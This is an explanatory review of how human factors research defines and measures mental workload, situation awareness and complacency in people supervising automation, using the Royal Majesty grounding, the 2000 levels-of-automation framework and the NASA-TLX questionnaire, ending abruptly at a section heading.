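# Mental workload, situation awareness and complacency in people who supervise automation, and how each is measured

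## What changes when a person supervises a machine

In supervisory control, a person sets up and watches an automated system and steps in when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. Plant operators and ships' officers work this way, as do airline pilots for most of a flight and, more recently, programmers who hand tasks to AI agents. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, use three main concepts to judge how well someone copes with this role. Mental workload is the demand a task makes on a person's mental capacity, relative to the capacity available. Situation awareness means noticing what matters in a changing situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires, so that the person misses its failures or notices them late. Researchers studied the three separately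 for years before a framework published in 2000 used them together as criteria for deciding what to automate.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A shipping accident illustrates all three. The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next day it ran onto a shoal 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was killed or injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

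The autopilot steered along a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable came loose. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and compass heading without correcting for wind or current. The only signs of the change were a one-second series of chirps and the small letters SOL and DR on a screen in the chart room, behind the bridge console. The receiver also flagged its output as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed it to read the flag. The map on the console therefore continued to show the ship on its track while the wind and sea pushed it to the west-southwest.

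Several safeguards should have caught this. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres. Both calculations now used the same speed and compass inputs, so they agreed. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they used coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed too. The depth alarm, which normally went off with less than 3 metres of water under the keel, was still at its harbour setting of zero.

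The one remaining independent source was Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and that the positions they showed were about a mile apart. The NTSB nonetheless concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked the receivers during the voyage.

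At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from seeing it, but he accepted it because it matched the displays. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the right one. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the master he had. He later testified that he did this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

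### What the terms pick out

Nobody measured the officers' workload, but it was probably low. The weather was clear, the sea was calm, and the watch officer was, in the NTSB's words, "out of the control loop". Too little demand can be as much of a problem for a supervisor as too much, and the autopilot's manual included a warning that a navigator who oversees a faultless system may lose interest in it.

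The NTSB used human factors researcher Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which divides it into perception, comprehension and projection. The officers failed in different ways at different moments. None of them noticed SOL and DR, which is a failure of perception. The second officer did learn of the red lights, which stood on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not normally visible from there. He failed at comprehension because he did not work out what seeing them implied. He therefore had no reason to anticipate a shoal, which would have been projection.

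Complacency is harder to establish because it requires a standard for how much monitoring is enough. The NTSB applied an old rule of seamanship, that a navigator should never depend on a single source of position, and by that rule the officers monitored far too little. The cruise line's looser written instructions required a position check at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how to make it or tell officers to compare GPS with Loran-C. The NTSB suggested that the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary because the GPS had worked well for more than three years.

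The official finding lists the officers' "overreliance" on automation, poor training and poor design as causes. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise industry's trade council, the NTSB called for critical alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them.

Trust, which is often confused with complacency, is a person's attitude that an automated system will do its job. The Royal Majesty's officers evidently trusted the GPS more than their other instruments, but how much people trust a system doesn't always match how closely they monitor it. An officer may trust a receiver completely and still check it every hour because the rules require it, or distrust it and be too busy to look.

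Automation bias is using an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. It concerns acting on advice, and relying on the map to identify a buoy is an example. Complacency concerns monitoring, and an example is overlooking SOL and DR for a day and a half. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice because automation bias includes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, and these look much like complacency from the outside. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that they overlap and that attention plays a central role in each.

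### From incident reports to experiments

The word complacency came into this research from aviation. In April 1976 NASA opened a confidential system to which pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else could report hazards. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months and already listed automation among the problems they wanted to study. One report came from Miami, where the computer that processed radar data for controllers failed for five minutes. The "display frozen" warning failed too, and the controllers' picture looked normal. The Royal Majesty's officers had much the same problem 19 years later.

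Analysts coded the incoming reports by type of problem, and in 1976 the types included complacency. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of complacency research (Gawron, 2019), gives the definition as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition puts a mood, a belief and a behaviour into one category. An analyst with only a written account of an incident can at best find evidence of the behaviour, and has to guess at the mood and the belief.

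Explaining an error by complacency can also be circular. If the only evidence that a pilot was complacent is that he missed a warning, complacency does not explain why he missed it. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation safety reference work, notes a related objection from critics, who call the concept a "folk model", meaning a broad term that replaces another broad term when it should be broken into smaller parts.

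Some evidence suggests that the smaller parts matter. Gawron describes a 1996 study in which Debra Jones and Endsley classified errors of situation awareness in 143 incidents from the NASA system. The largest group was failures to monitor. People most often failed to monitor because another task distracted them, and over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason. The reports were voluntary, so the proportions may not hold for flying in general. Still, a coder who attributed every monitoring failure to self-satisfaction would have misclassified many of them.

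In 1980 Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher, and Renwick Curry warned that crews may come to depend on a backup alarm and stop looking at the primary indicator. The NTSB later thought this could have happened on the Royal Majesty, where the officers waited for the autopilot's alarm and did not watch for the SOL and DR indications. In 1981 Wiener called for experiments on complacency. Experiments avoid much of the trouble with incident reports because the researcher decides when the automation fails, so the total number of failures is known and every participant faces the same ones. The first experiment on complacency, a flight simulation, appeared in 1993.

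### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out a general argument for why supervisors of automation would struggle. She was mainly concerned with industrial process plants, and began with how designers divide up the work. They automate whatever they can, often because they regard the operator as unreliable, and leave the operator with the tasks they could not think how to automate. Typically, the operator is left to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

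People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Another traditional remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". This is nearly what happened on the Royal Majesty, where officers copied coordinates every hour from a screen that also displayed SOL and DR.

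If a plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions one by one as the computer makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge doubted that the operator had any good basis for doing so.

Taking over is also difficult, because manual skill deteriorates without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators usually need to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs more skill than normal. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant, which is a problem of situation awareness, though Bainbridge did not use the term. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing.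 A supervisor who must act at once has no time to do this.

Workload rises at the same moment, because the out-of-practice operator must keep correcting clumsy actions. A supervisor may therefore have almost nothing to do for months and then far too much for ten minutes, and an average over the whole period would describe neither situation.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The Royal Majesty's second officer had learned the ship's bridge system in three weeks on the job, with no simulator and no exam. The NTSB thought he probably had very little experience of recognising malfunctions.

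Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and examples, and ran no new experiment. Some of the claims are stronger than the evidence behind them. Watching a nearly empty display for hours may be "humanly impossible", but a ship's officer also has other instruments, a window and a lookout, and the vigilance studies do not establish how well a person monitors under those conditions. The argument about taking over from the machine seems stronger because it depends only on the premise that unused skills fade.

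### A working definition and four kinds of measure

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey drew a three-part definition of complacency from the literature: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often than some standard or optimum, and the shortfall has an observable effect on performance. The definition no longer includes self-satisfaction, so researchers can apply it without guessing at anyone's mood.

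The Royal Majesty case meets all three conditions if the standard is the rule about two sources of position. But the second condition does not specify who sets the standard or on what grounds. Every check takes time and attention, so even an ideal supervisor would not check a very reliable system constantly. Under the third condition, an officer who never checks a GPS receiver that never fails is not complacent, even though his habits may be exactly those of the officers who ran aground.

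The Royal Majesty case also does not fully match the laboratory findings. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs when people have several tasks and manual work competes with the automation for their attention. The ship's officers seem to have had little else to do, so their lapse may have been closer to the vigilance problem Bainbridge described.

Researchers measure workload, awareness, complacency and trust in four main ways. They use questionnaires to have people rate their own workload, awareness or attitudes. They measure task performance by counting what people got right, missed or did late. One such measure is the detection rate, the share of automation failures that the supervisor notices. They observe behaviour, for example by using a gaze-tracking camera to record where a supervisor looked and how often. They also infer how hard a person is working from bodily signals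 such as heart rate or brain activity.

The choice of measure makes a large difference for complacency. An officer who misses the letters DR (dead reckoning) on a screen may never have looked at it, or may have looked at it while copying down coordinates. A count of missed failures does not distinguish between these cases.

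## The 2000 framework for choosing what to automate

Bainbridge complained in 1983 that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a more deliberate method in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. A designer would look at each part of a task separately, choose how much of it to automate, and judge the choice mainly by its effects on the person who supervises the automation. The four effects they told designers to check were mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill.

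### Four stages and ten levels

The framework uses a simple four-stage model of how a person does any task: they take in information, make sense of it, decide what to do, and do it. A machine can do some or all of the work at each stage. In air traffic control, radar automates the first stage, information acquisition, by locating aircraft and showing them on a screen. Software that predicts whether two flight paths will meet automates the second, information analysis. The third stage, decision selection, is choosing which aircraft should turn, and the fourth, action implementation, is sending the instruction to the cockpit.

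One system can automate these stages to very different extents. An air traffic controller may rely entirely on radar for aircraft positions but still decide every turn unaided, so calling a control room "highly automated" means little without saying which stage is automated.

To describe how far a machine takes over, the authors adapted a scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the version that Parasuraman and colleagues give for decisions, the levels run roughly as follows:

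1. The person decides and acts without any help from the computer.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and then tells the person.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only on request.
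9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether it tells the person.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

For a supervisor, the step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most. At level 6 the machine no longer waits for approval, as it does at level 5, but acts unless the person stops it, so a distracted supervisor lets its mistakes through instead of causing delay. From level 7 upward the person has no say beforehand, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person finds out afterwards.

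The ten steps suit decisions better than the other stages. For acquiring and analysing information, the framework uses an unnumbered range from low to high. For instance, a display that highlights important aircraft automates less than one that hides the unimportant ones, because the controller can still see every aircraft and disagree with the selection.

### Effects on people first, then reliability and cost

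The designer provisionally chooses which stages to automate and at what level, then works out how that choice would affect the supervisor's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss. If the effects look bad, the designer changes the level. If they look acceptable, the designer then evaluates the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Designers are meant to repeat this process more than once.

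Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens thought automation could reduce workload considerably, especially when it gathers scattered information into one display. But it can also add work. Wiener called automation "clumsy" when it helps during quiet periods and requires attention during busy ones, as when a crew has to reprogram the flight computer shortly before landing.

In the 2000 framework, the main concern about situation awareness was automated decisions. People are less likely to notice a change when another person or a machine makes it than when they make it themselves. A controller who chooses every turn has to study the traffic, but if a computer chooses, the controller can get through the shift without studying it.

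Complacency becomes a concern when automation is highly but not perfectly reliable. The supervisor may stop checking the machine and the information it works from, and so miss a rare failure. The 2000 paper cites experimental evidence for this, including the 1993 flight simulation that Parasuraman helped run. It also describes complacency as over-trust, and so uses one term for both an attitude and a monitoring behaviour.

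Loss of skill is one of the four criteria because the framework, like most real systems, treats the supervisor as the backup. When the computer fails, a controller could be alert, unhurried and fully aware of the traffic, and still resolve the conflict badly from lack of practice. The other three criteria would not reveal this problem. In the framework, lost awareness, complacency and lost skill together contribute to what engineers call being "out of the loop", an argument similar to Bainbridge's about plant operators.

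In the second round, the designer considers how often the automation will be wrong and how much harm an error would do. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high levels of automation for low-stakes decisions and for cases where a person has no time to act, as with equipment that pulls up a combat aircraft that would otherwise hit the ground. For other dangerous decisions, they preferred that the machine suggest options and a person choose.

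The framework contains no rule for trading one effect against another. If a design lowers both workload and awareness, as many do, the designer has to decide which effect matters more without a common unit for comparing them. The method was presented as a guide, with no claim that it would produce a single correct answer.

The framework's list of mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill gave researchers a convenient set of things to measure when comparing designs. Later studies kept the first three together but often left out loss of skill. This may be because skills take months to fade, while an experimenter can measure the other three in an afternoon.

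### A conflict-warning aid at two levels

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and a conflict is a predicted breach of that distance. Suppose an automated aid predicts that two aircraft at the same altitude will come too close in eight minutes, and works out that the northern one should turn right by 15 degrees. At level 4, the aid suggests the turn to the controller, who accepts it or chooses another solution and then radios the crew. At level 6, the aid sends the instruction to the crew itself after 30 seconds unless the controller vetoes it.

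Both designs acquire and analyze information in the same way and differ only in the decision and the action. The designer can consider the four effects in turn. Level 6 spares the controller a decision and a radio call, but imposes a deadline that may come while the controller is busy with something else. It probably reduces awareness, because an aircraft can turn without the controller having worked out why. Too little monitoring also becomes more dangerous, because a suggestion takes effect even if the controller hasn't examined it. After a year at level 6, the controller will have resolved few conflicts by hand. Level 4 can also cause problems of this kind, because a busy controller may show automation bias by accepting every suggestion without looking at the traffic.

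The next criteria are the automation's reliability and the consequences of errors. In an invented example, an airspace has 20 conflicts a day and the aid proposes a bad solution to one in 200, or one every ten days. If controllers at level 4 catch 90% of the bad solutions, one gets through every 100 days. If controllers at level 6 catch only 60%, one gets through every 25 days, which makes level 4 look four times as safe.

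But controllers at level 4 can also overlook a good suggestion, and then nobody resolves the conflict. If this happens once in 500 conflicts, it adds about one failure every 25 days. This brings the total at level 4 to about one failure every 20 days, slightly more than at level 6, where the aid acts even if the controller overlooks its suggestion.

So the better design depends on how often controllers miss bad advice and how often they overlook good advice, which a designer can learn only by studying controllers. The four effects on people are reasons to expect controllers to catch fewer errors at level 6, but a designer can't use them to predict whether the share caught will fall from 90% to 60% or only to 88%. Researchers did later pool experiments to see how performance changes with the degree of automation.

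### The objection that these are folk concepts

The framework assumes that designers can measure workload, situation awareness and complacency and use them in explanations. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) denied this in *Human factors and folk models*, with complacency as their main example. They argued that such "folk models" only replace one broad label with another. An analyst who attributes a missed warning to complacency still does not know whether the warning was hard to see, whether the crew was busy, or whether checking had ever been worth the effort.

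Circular reasoning about complacency is harder to spot when it involves a second concept. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats an example he credits to the researcher John Flach, in which complacency is the explanation for people losing situation awareness, and that loss is also the evidence that they are complacent.

Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that nothing could refute these concepts. For example, no result can count against the claim that complacent crews miss failures if the only evidence of complacency is a missed failure. Finally, they objected that people apply the concepts to situations for which they were not designed. They proposed that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance.

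### The 2008 reply

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered in 2008 with *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They cited many experiments and argued that the three concepts are distinct from performance and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, with help from computer models.

Two pilots may score the same for holding altitude, though one does it easily and the other is at the limit of what she can manage. Their ratings of effort, their heart rates and their ability to do a second task at the same time may differ. If those differences also predict which pilot will make mistakes when the weather worsens, workload is distinct from performance.

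The same goes for situation awareness. A controller who understands the traffic can still choose a poor turn, and one who misunderstands it can get a good result by luck. Experimenters can stop the simulation and ask where the aircraft are, which gives a score that does not depend on how the episode ends. Measuring awareness separately from the outcome answers the charges of relabelling and circularity, but only in studies that do it.

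Different measures of mental workload can disagree. *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload* (De Waard and Lewis-Evans, 2014) compares mental with physical load. A scientist can measure the force needed to lift an object, but the difficulty of lifting it depends on the lifter's fitness and training. Mental workload is relative in the same way and has no standard unit. If a pilot reports an easy flight but her heart rate suggests a hard one, researchers have no agreed way to decide which is right.

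De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, quotes the reply's view that "falsifiability of the construct itself is a meaningless notion". Workload is a concept, so it cannot be true or false, but an experiment can refute a claim about it, such as "this display reduces workload".

That seems right, but a researcher who finds no change in the ratings can still check heart rate, then eye movements, and report whichever changed. The claim about the display can be refuted only if the researcher decides in advance which measure will count.

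The 2008 reply is weakest on complacency. The 2000 framework had named complacency, but in the reply the same authors defended situation awareness, workload and trust instead. The change is understandable because they had already described complacency as over-trust, and trust is easier to study. Researchers can ask people about trust and can find too little of it as well as too much. Identifying complacency also requires a standard of adequate monitoring, and critics had made complacency their main target. The new grouping caught on, and some researchers now abbreviate it to TWSA.

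But evidence that researchers can measure trust, an attitude, does not show that they can measure a shortfall in monitoring, so the reply did not answer Dekker and Hollnagel's best example. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 definition includes an explicit standard for monitoring, so it answers the example better, provided that someone records how often people actually check.

Dekker and Hollnagel's own remedy has a problem too, because when automation is very reliable, a supervisor's results look good until the automation fails. The Royal Majesty was in trouble for more than 33 hours before it ran aground, and for most of that time a study of outcomes would have found nothing wrong. If "performance" includes how often the officers compared their two receivers, a study could have detected the problem on the first day. In that case the critics' remedy and the 2010 definition lead to much the same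 measurement, and the disagreement is mainly about what to call it.

### Prediction, and verdicts after the fact

De Winter tried to settle the dispute by comparing it with an older one. In the 1930s a committee of British physicists and psychologists considered whether sensations such as loudness could be measured. Lengths can be added by laying two rods end to end, but the committee found no equivalent operation for sensations and concluded in 1940 that they were not quantities. The American psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens, whose loudness scale was the committee's main target, replied with a looser definition of measurement as assigning numbers according to a consistent rule.

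De Winter, following the statistician David Hand, places every measurement between two extremes. At one extreme, the numbers represent a relation in the world, as with length. At the other, the measuring procedure defines what is being measured, and the numbers are useful if they predict something. For example, a quality-of-life score could help predict suicide even if no single quantity called quality of life exists. De Winter puts workload and situation awareness near this second extreme. On that view, it hardly matters whether awareness is a real thing in a controller's head, as long as the score helps predict errors.

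Dekker rejected the compromise in 2015 because people outside the laboratory do not use the concepts that way. He describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. He also says that 85% of the Australian transport safety agency's reports in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness. After an accident, he argues, anyone can find a fact that the operator did not know, call the gap a loss of awareness and treat it as a failure of duty.

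The 2008 reply does not answer this objection, because its evidence comes from studies that took measurements, and investigators usually have none. The NTSB applied Endsley's three levels to the Royal Majesty's officers using testimony and the record of the voyage, and nobody had tested what the officers understood at the time. Its analysis is still useful because it separates failures of perception from failures of comprehension. But it is a reconstruction, and a court that treated it as a measured deficiency in the second officer would be making the mistake Dekker describes. The objection applies to careless use of the concept and does not undermine the experiments.

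### What a level of automation leaves out

Dekker and Woods (2002) made a separate criticism of the ten-level scale in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts had proposed comparing people and machines function by function and giving each function to whichever did it better. Engineers later called such comparisons MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argued that dividing up tasks like this cannot work, because a new machine changes the tasks. People adapt their skills and routines to it and take on work that did not exist before. Dekker and Woods thought designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

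*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes an example from a 1996 study by Richard Cook and Woods, in which a hospital introduced a computerised system for monitoring patients during heart operations. The system's standard display did not let the anaesthetic team follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation technicians connected and labelled the sensors, set them to zero, assigned them to a particular window and opened that window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time. On the framework's scale, the system is simply a machine that acquires and displays information, and the scale does not record the extra work or the reason for it.

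This goes too far as a criticism of the whole 2000 framework. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wrote in their abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so they made its effects on people their main test. In 2008 they complained that the critics had misdescribed their approach. A designer who followed the procedure and watched an anaesthetic team at work could have discovered the extra preparation when assessing workload.

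The criticism is fair if it applies only to the scale. The Royal Majesty's autopilot was at the same level before and after the antenna cable came loose. The quality of the position data and the officers' chance of noticing a problem had changed, but neither affects the level. The scale also implies that more automation always means less control for the person, but a chart that displays the ship's true position gives a navigator more control.

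Some designs are easy to place on the scale. Hollnagel and Dekker discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, which had software that could push the nose down, and the pilots did not know the software existed. Two of these aircraft crashed. Software that acts without telling the crew sits near the top of the scale, and under the 2000 procedure, designers would have needed a strong justification for putting it there, given the possible consequences of an error.

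It is less certain whether levels of automation predict how people behave in complicated workplaces. Responding to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on how individuals process information may not describe operators of complex systems well. They welcome his suggestion that researchers should also model teamwork and trust. Several people work together in a control room, and they warn each other and divide the work in ways that no designer assigned.

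Designers have also stopped treating the level of automation as fixed. In *Human automation interaction research*, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) trace the growth of adaptive automation, in which the machine takes on more or less of the work as conditions change, sometimes according to an estimate of the operator's state. If the machine uses a measurement of workload to divide the work, an error in that measurement can make it hand a task back to someone who is already overloaded.

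The levels are still in use, increasingly in combination with other methods. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) combines them with team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines work together on a task. For the conflict-warning aid, a level would specify that the computer acts after 30 seconds. A pattern could add who watches the countdown and what the controller's colleague does when the controller is busy.

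## The NASA Task Load Index: measuring mental workload by questionnaire

A designer who follows the 2000 framework has to find out how hard a proposed system would make its supervisor work, usually by having people try the system and then asking them. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart of NASA and Lowell Staveland of San Jose State University developed in the 1980s, initially for aviation. It has since replaced most of its rivals. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) found 270 papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured mental workload at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and only two used a different measure.

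### From nineteen factors to six scales

In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland (1988) defined workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance, so it depends on the person as well as the task. They acknowledged that nobody can check a rating against a true value, because workload has no clear zero or upper limit and no standard unit.

The research behind the index began with a survey that asked people in many occupations which of 19 factors were related to workload. They rejected almost none of them, and more than 60% thought that at least 14 of the factors amounted to the same thing as workload. So if two people each give a single rating of "workload", one may be rating time pressure and the other effort.

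The researchers then pooled 16 experiments, ranging from memory tests to flight simulation, in which 247 people rated nine factors and also gave one overall rating. Beforehand, people had picked time pressure as the most important factor. But their ratings of task difficulty matched their overall ratings more closely, with a correlation of 0.83 against 0.60 for time pressure. (Few of the experiments had varied time pressure on purpose, which may explain some of this.) Hart and Staveland dropped fatigue, which people seemed to regard as separate from workload, and stress, which overlapped with nearly everything else. They split task difficulty into mental and physical demand, and merged mental and physical effort. They wanted no more than six scales, so that people could fill them in at work:

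- **Mental demand:** how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took.
- **Physical demand:** how much pushing, pulling, turning and other activity it took.
- **Temporal demand:** how much time pressure the person felt.
- **Performance:** how successful the person thinks they were.
- **Effort:** how hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to do that well.
- **Frustration:** how insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed they felt.

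Each scale is a line with 20 equal steps, which researchers score from 0 to 100. Five of the scales run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor because people who do well usually have a lower workload.

NASA's manual includes "complacent" among the words describing the calm end of the frustration scale, so a supervisor who feels complacent should get a lower workload score. Complacency here is a mood, as in the 1976 incident reports, and does not necessarily mean that the person is monitoring too little.

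### Weights and a worked example

The six scales make 15 pairs. For each pair, the person picks the scale that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it, so weights run from 0 to 5 and always add up to 15. The overall score is

$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rating on a scale and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose an operator has just spent an hour supervising an automated plant and answers as follows:

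| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 290 | 15 | 960 |

The weighted score is 960 / 15 = 64. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and simply average the six ratings. This average, called the raw TLX, is 290 / 6 = 48.3 here.

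Both scores use the same six ratings, so the gap of almost 16 points comes entirely from the weighting. In the plain average, each scale counts for a sixth of the total. The weights make mental demand count for a third and remove physical demand. The weighted score is higher whenever the scales with high ratings also tend to get high weights, which is likely if people pick the scales that gave them the most trouble. With these six ratings, different answers to the 15 pairs could put the weighted score anywhere from 32 to 64.7.

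Physical demand has a large effect on the plain average for people who sit at a screen. Leaving it out of the example raises that average from 48.3 to 56, which closes about half the gap. Real data show a similar pattern. *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) analysed ratings from more than 700 missions by 20 fighter pilots. The average was 43.2 without weights and 47.0 with them. Physical demand averaged about 14, while the other five scales averaged between 41 and 55. A reader who compares a weighted score from one study with a raw score from another may therefore see a difference in workload that isn't there.

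### Adding a second task

The main behavioural method is to give people a secondary task and see how much worse they do at it as the main task gets harder. In an invented example, an air traffic controller has to press a button whenever she hears a tone. She responds in time to 98% of the tones when she has nothing else to do, 90% in light traffic and 60% in heavy traffic. If she put the traffic first throughout, the decline indicates how much of her capacity the traffic was taking up.

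The method depends on the two tasks competing for the same capacity. According to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have several limited pools of attention. A driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading and driving both need the eyes. So a controller might respond to every tone even while a cluttered radar screen overwhelms her. The extra task can also disrupt the main one. Researchers can reduce this problem by using a task the controller already has to do, such as answering routine radio calls.

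A secondary task can show workload changing from minute to minute, and its results do not depend on memory or on how someone interprets the word "effort". But it does not detect frustration, or the strain on someone who keeps up with both tasks by working harder. The questionnaire can detect both, but it normally gives one score for a whole stretch of work.

Both methods can make automation look successful when the person supervising it is monitoring it poorly. An operator who has stopped checking the automation has capacity to spare, so he will do well on a secondary task and may truthfully report a low workload. Hart and Staveland noted that people can reduce their workload by dropping tasks or lowering their standards. Singh, Tiwari and Singh had 120 people without pilot training operate a flight simulation and look for malfunctions in its automation. When the automation was highly reliable,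 people became worse at detecting its malfunctions, while their NASA-TLX scores fell between the first and last sessions.

### Why watching can be hard work

Automation often leaves people monitoring a task they used to do themselves. People who monitor a display for rare signals report a high workload, made up mainly of mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They also become less engaged and more distressed, and these effects grow as the task gets harder. Hart (2006) wrote in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, a review of 550 studies, that vigilance tasks that seem undemanding can have an extremely high workload, and named boredom as a cause.

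Researchers have used these ratings in a dispute over why people get worse at monitoring over time. In 1997 Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed that people become mindless and withdraw their effort. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, using two types of vigilance task, the NASA-TLX and a stress questionnaire. If people had withdrawn their effort, they should have found the work easy. The researchers concluded instead that monitoring takes effort that people cannot sustain. If so, telling a supervisor to try harder is unlikely to help for long.

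The NASA-TLX does not show what kind of mental work makes monitoring hard, so *Viewing the Workload of Vigilance Through the Lenses of the NASA-TLX* compares it with the Multiple Resource Questionnaire (MRQ), which has separate items for demands such as short-term memory and recognising speech.

Vigilance experiments also require people to keep looking, which many real supervisory jobs do not enforce. Babaei and colleagues cite Rebecca Grier's 2015 review of published NASA-TLX scores, in which two groups of people who did nothing but wait averaged 12.0 and 14.8, whereas Morten Hertzum found an average of 42 across 556 papers. A supervisor's score could probably fall near either end of this range, depending on how hard the supervisor tries to monitor. The same automation might therefore raise workload for a conscientious operator and lower it for one who has stopped looking.

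Very low workload, or underload, is also a hazard. Dick de Waard and Karel Brookhuis argued in 1996 that people perform best at an intermediate level of workload. The Royal Majesty's officers were probably underloaded. Designers who treat every drop in the score as an improvement could cause underload without noticing.

The relationship between workload and performance is more complicated than a simple curve. Babaei and colleagues point out that people adapt to overload and underload by changing their effort or their goals, so their performance may hold steady for a while. Performance can also affect workload ratings, because people who fail at a task tend to rate its workload higher.

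### Whether the ratings can be combined

Averaging the six ratings assumes that ten points of frustration count for as much as ten points of mental demand, and that the step from 20 to 30 equals the step from 70 to 80. Hart and Staveland conceded that their numbers "may not have provided even interval data", meaning that equal steps on a scale may not reflect equal differences in experience. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) found in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* that researchers can usually treat the steps on each scale as equal when analysing groups, but that one person's ratings can only be ranked. They concluded that both the weighted and the raw method of combining the scales are meaningless, and recommended analysing each scale separately.

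One practical defence of the index rests on de Winter's view that a workload score need not represent a real quantity if it predicts something. In Hart and Staveland's validation study, the six ratings together accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation in people's overall workload ratings, depending on the type of task. This is good evidence that the scales cover most of what people mean by workload. But a designer wants to predict errors, and a close match between two sets of ratings by the same people does not show that either set predicts them.

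Analyzing the scales separately has drawbacks too. A researcher who tests six scales at the usual 5% threshold has about a 26% chance of at least one false positive if the scales are independent, so the threshold has to be stricter. If a new display reduces time pressure but increases frustration, someone still has to decide whether it is better. Hart sees the separate scales mainly as a diagnostic tool that designers can use to trace high workload to its source. That seems a reasonable use even if Bolton and colleagues are right about the total.

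### Whether the weights help

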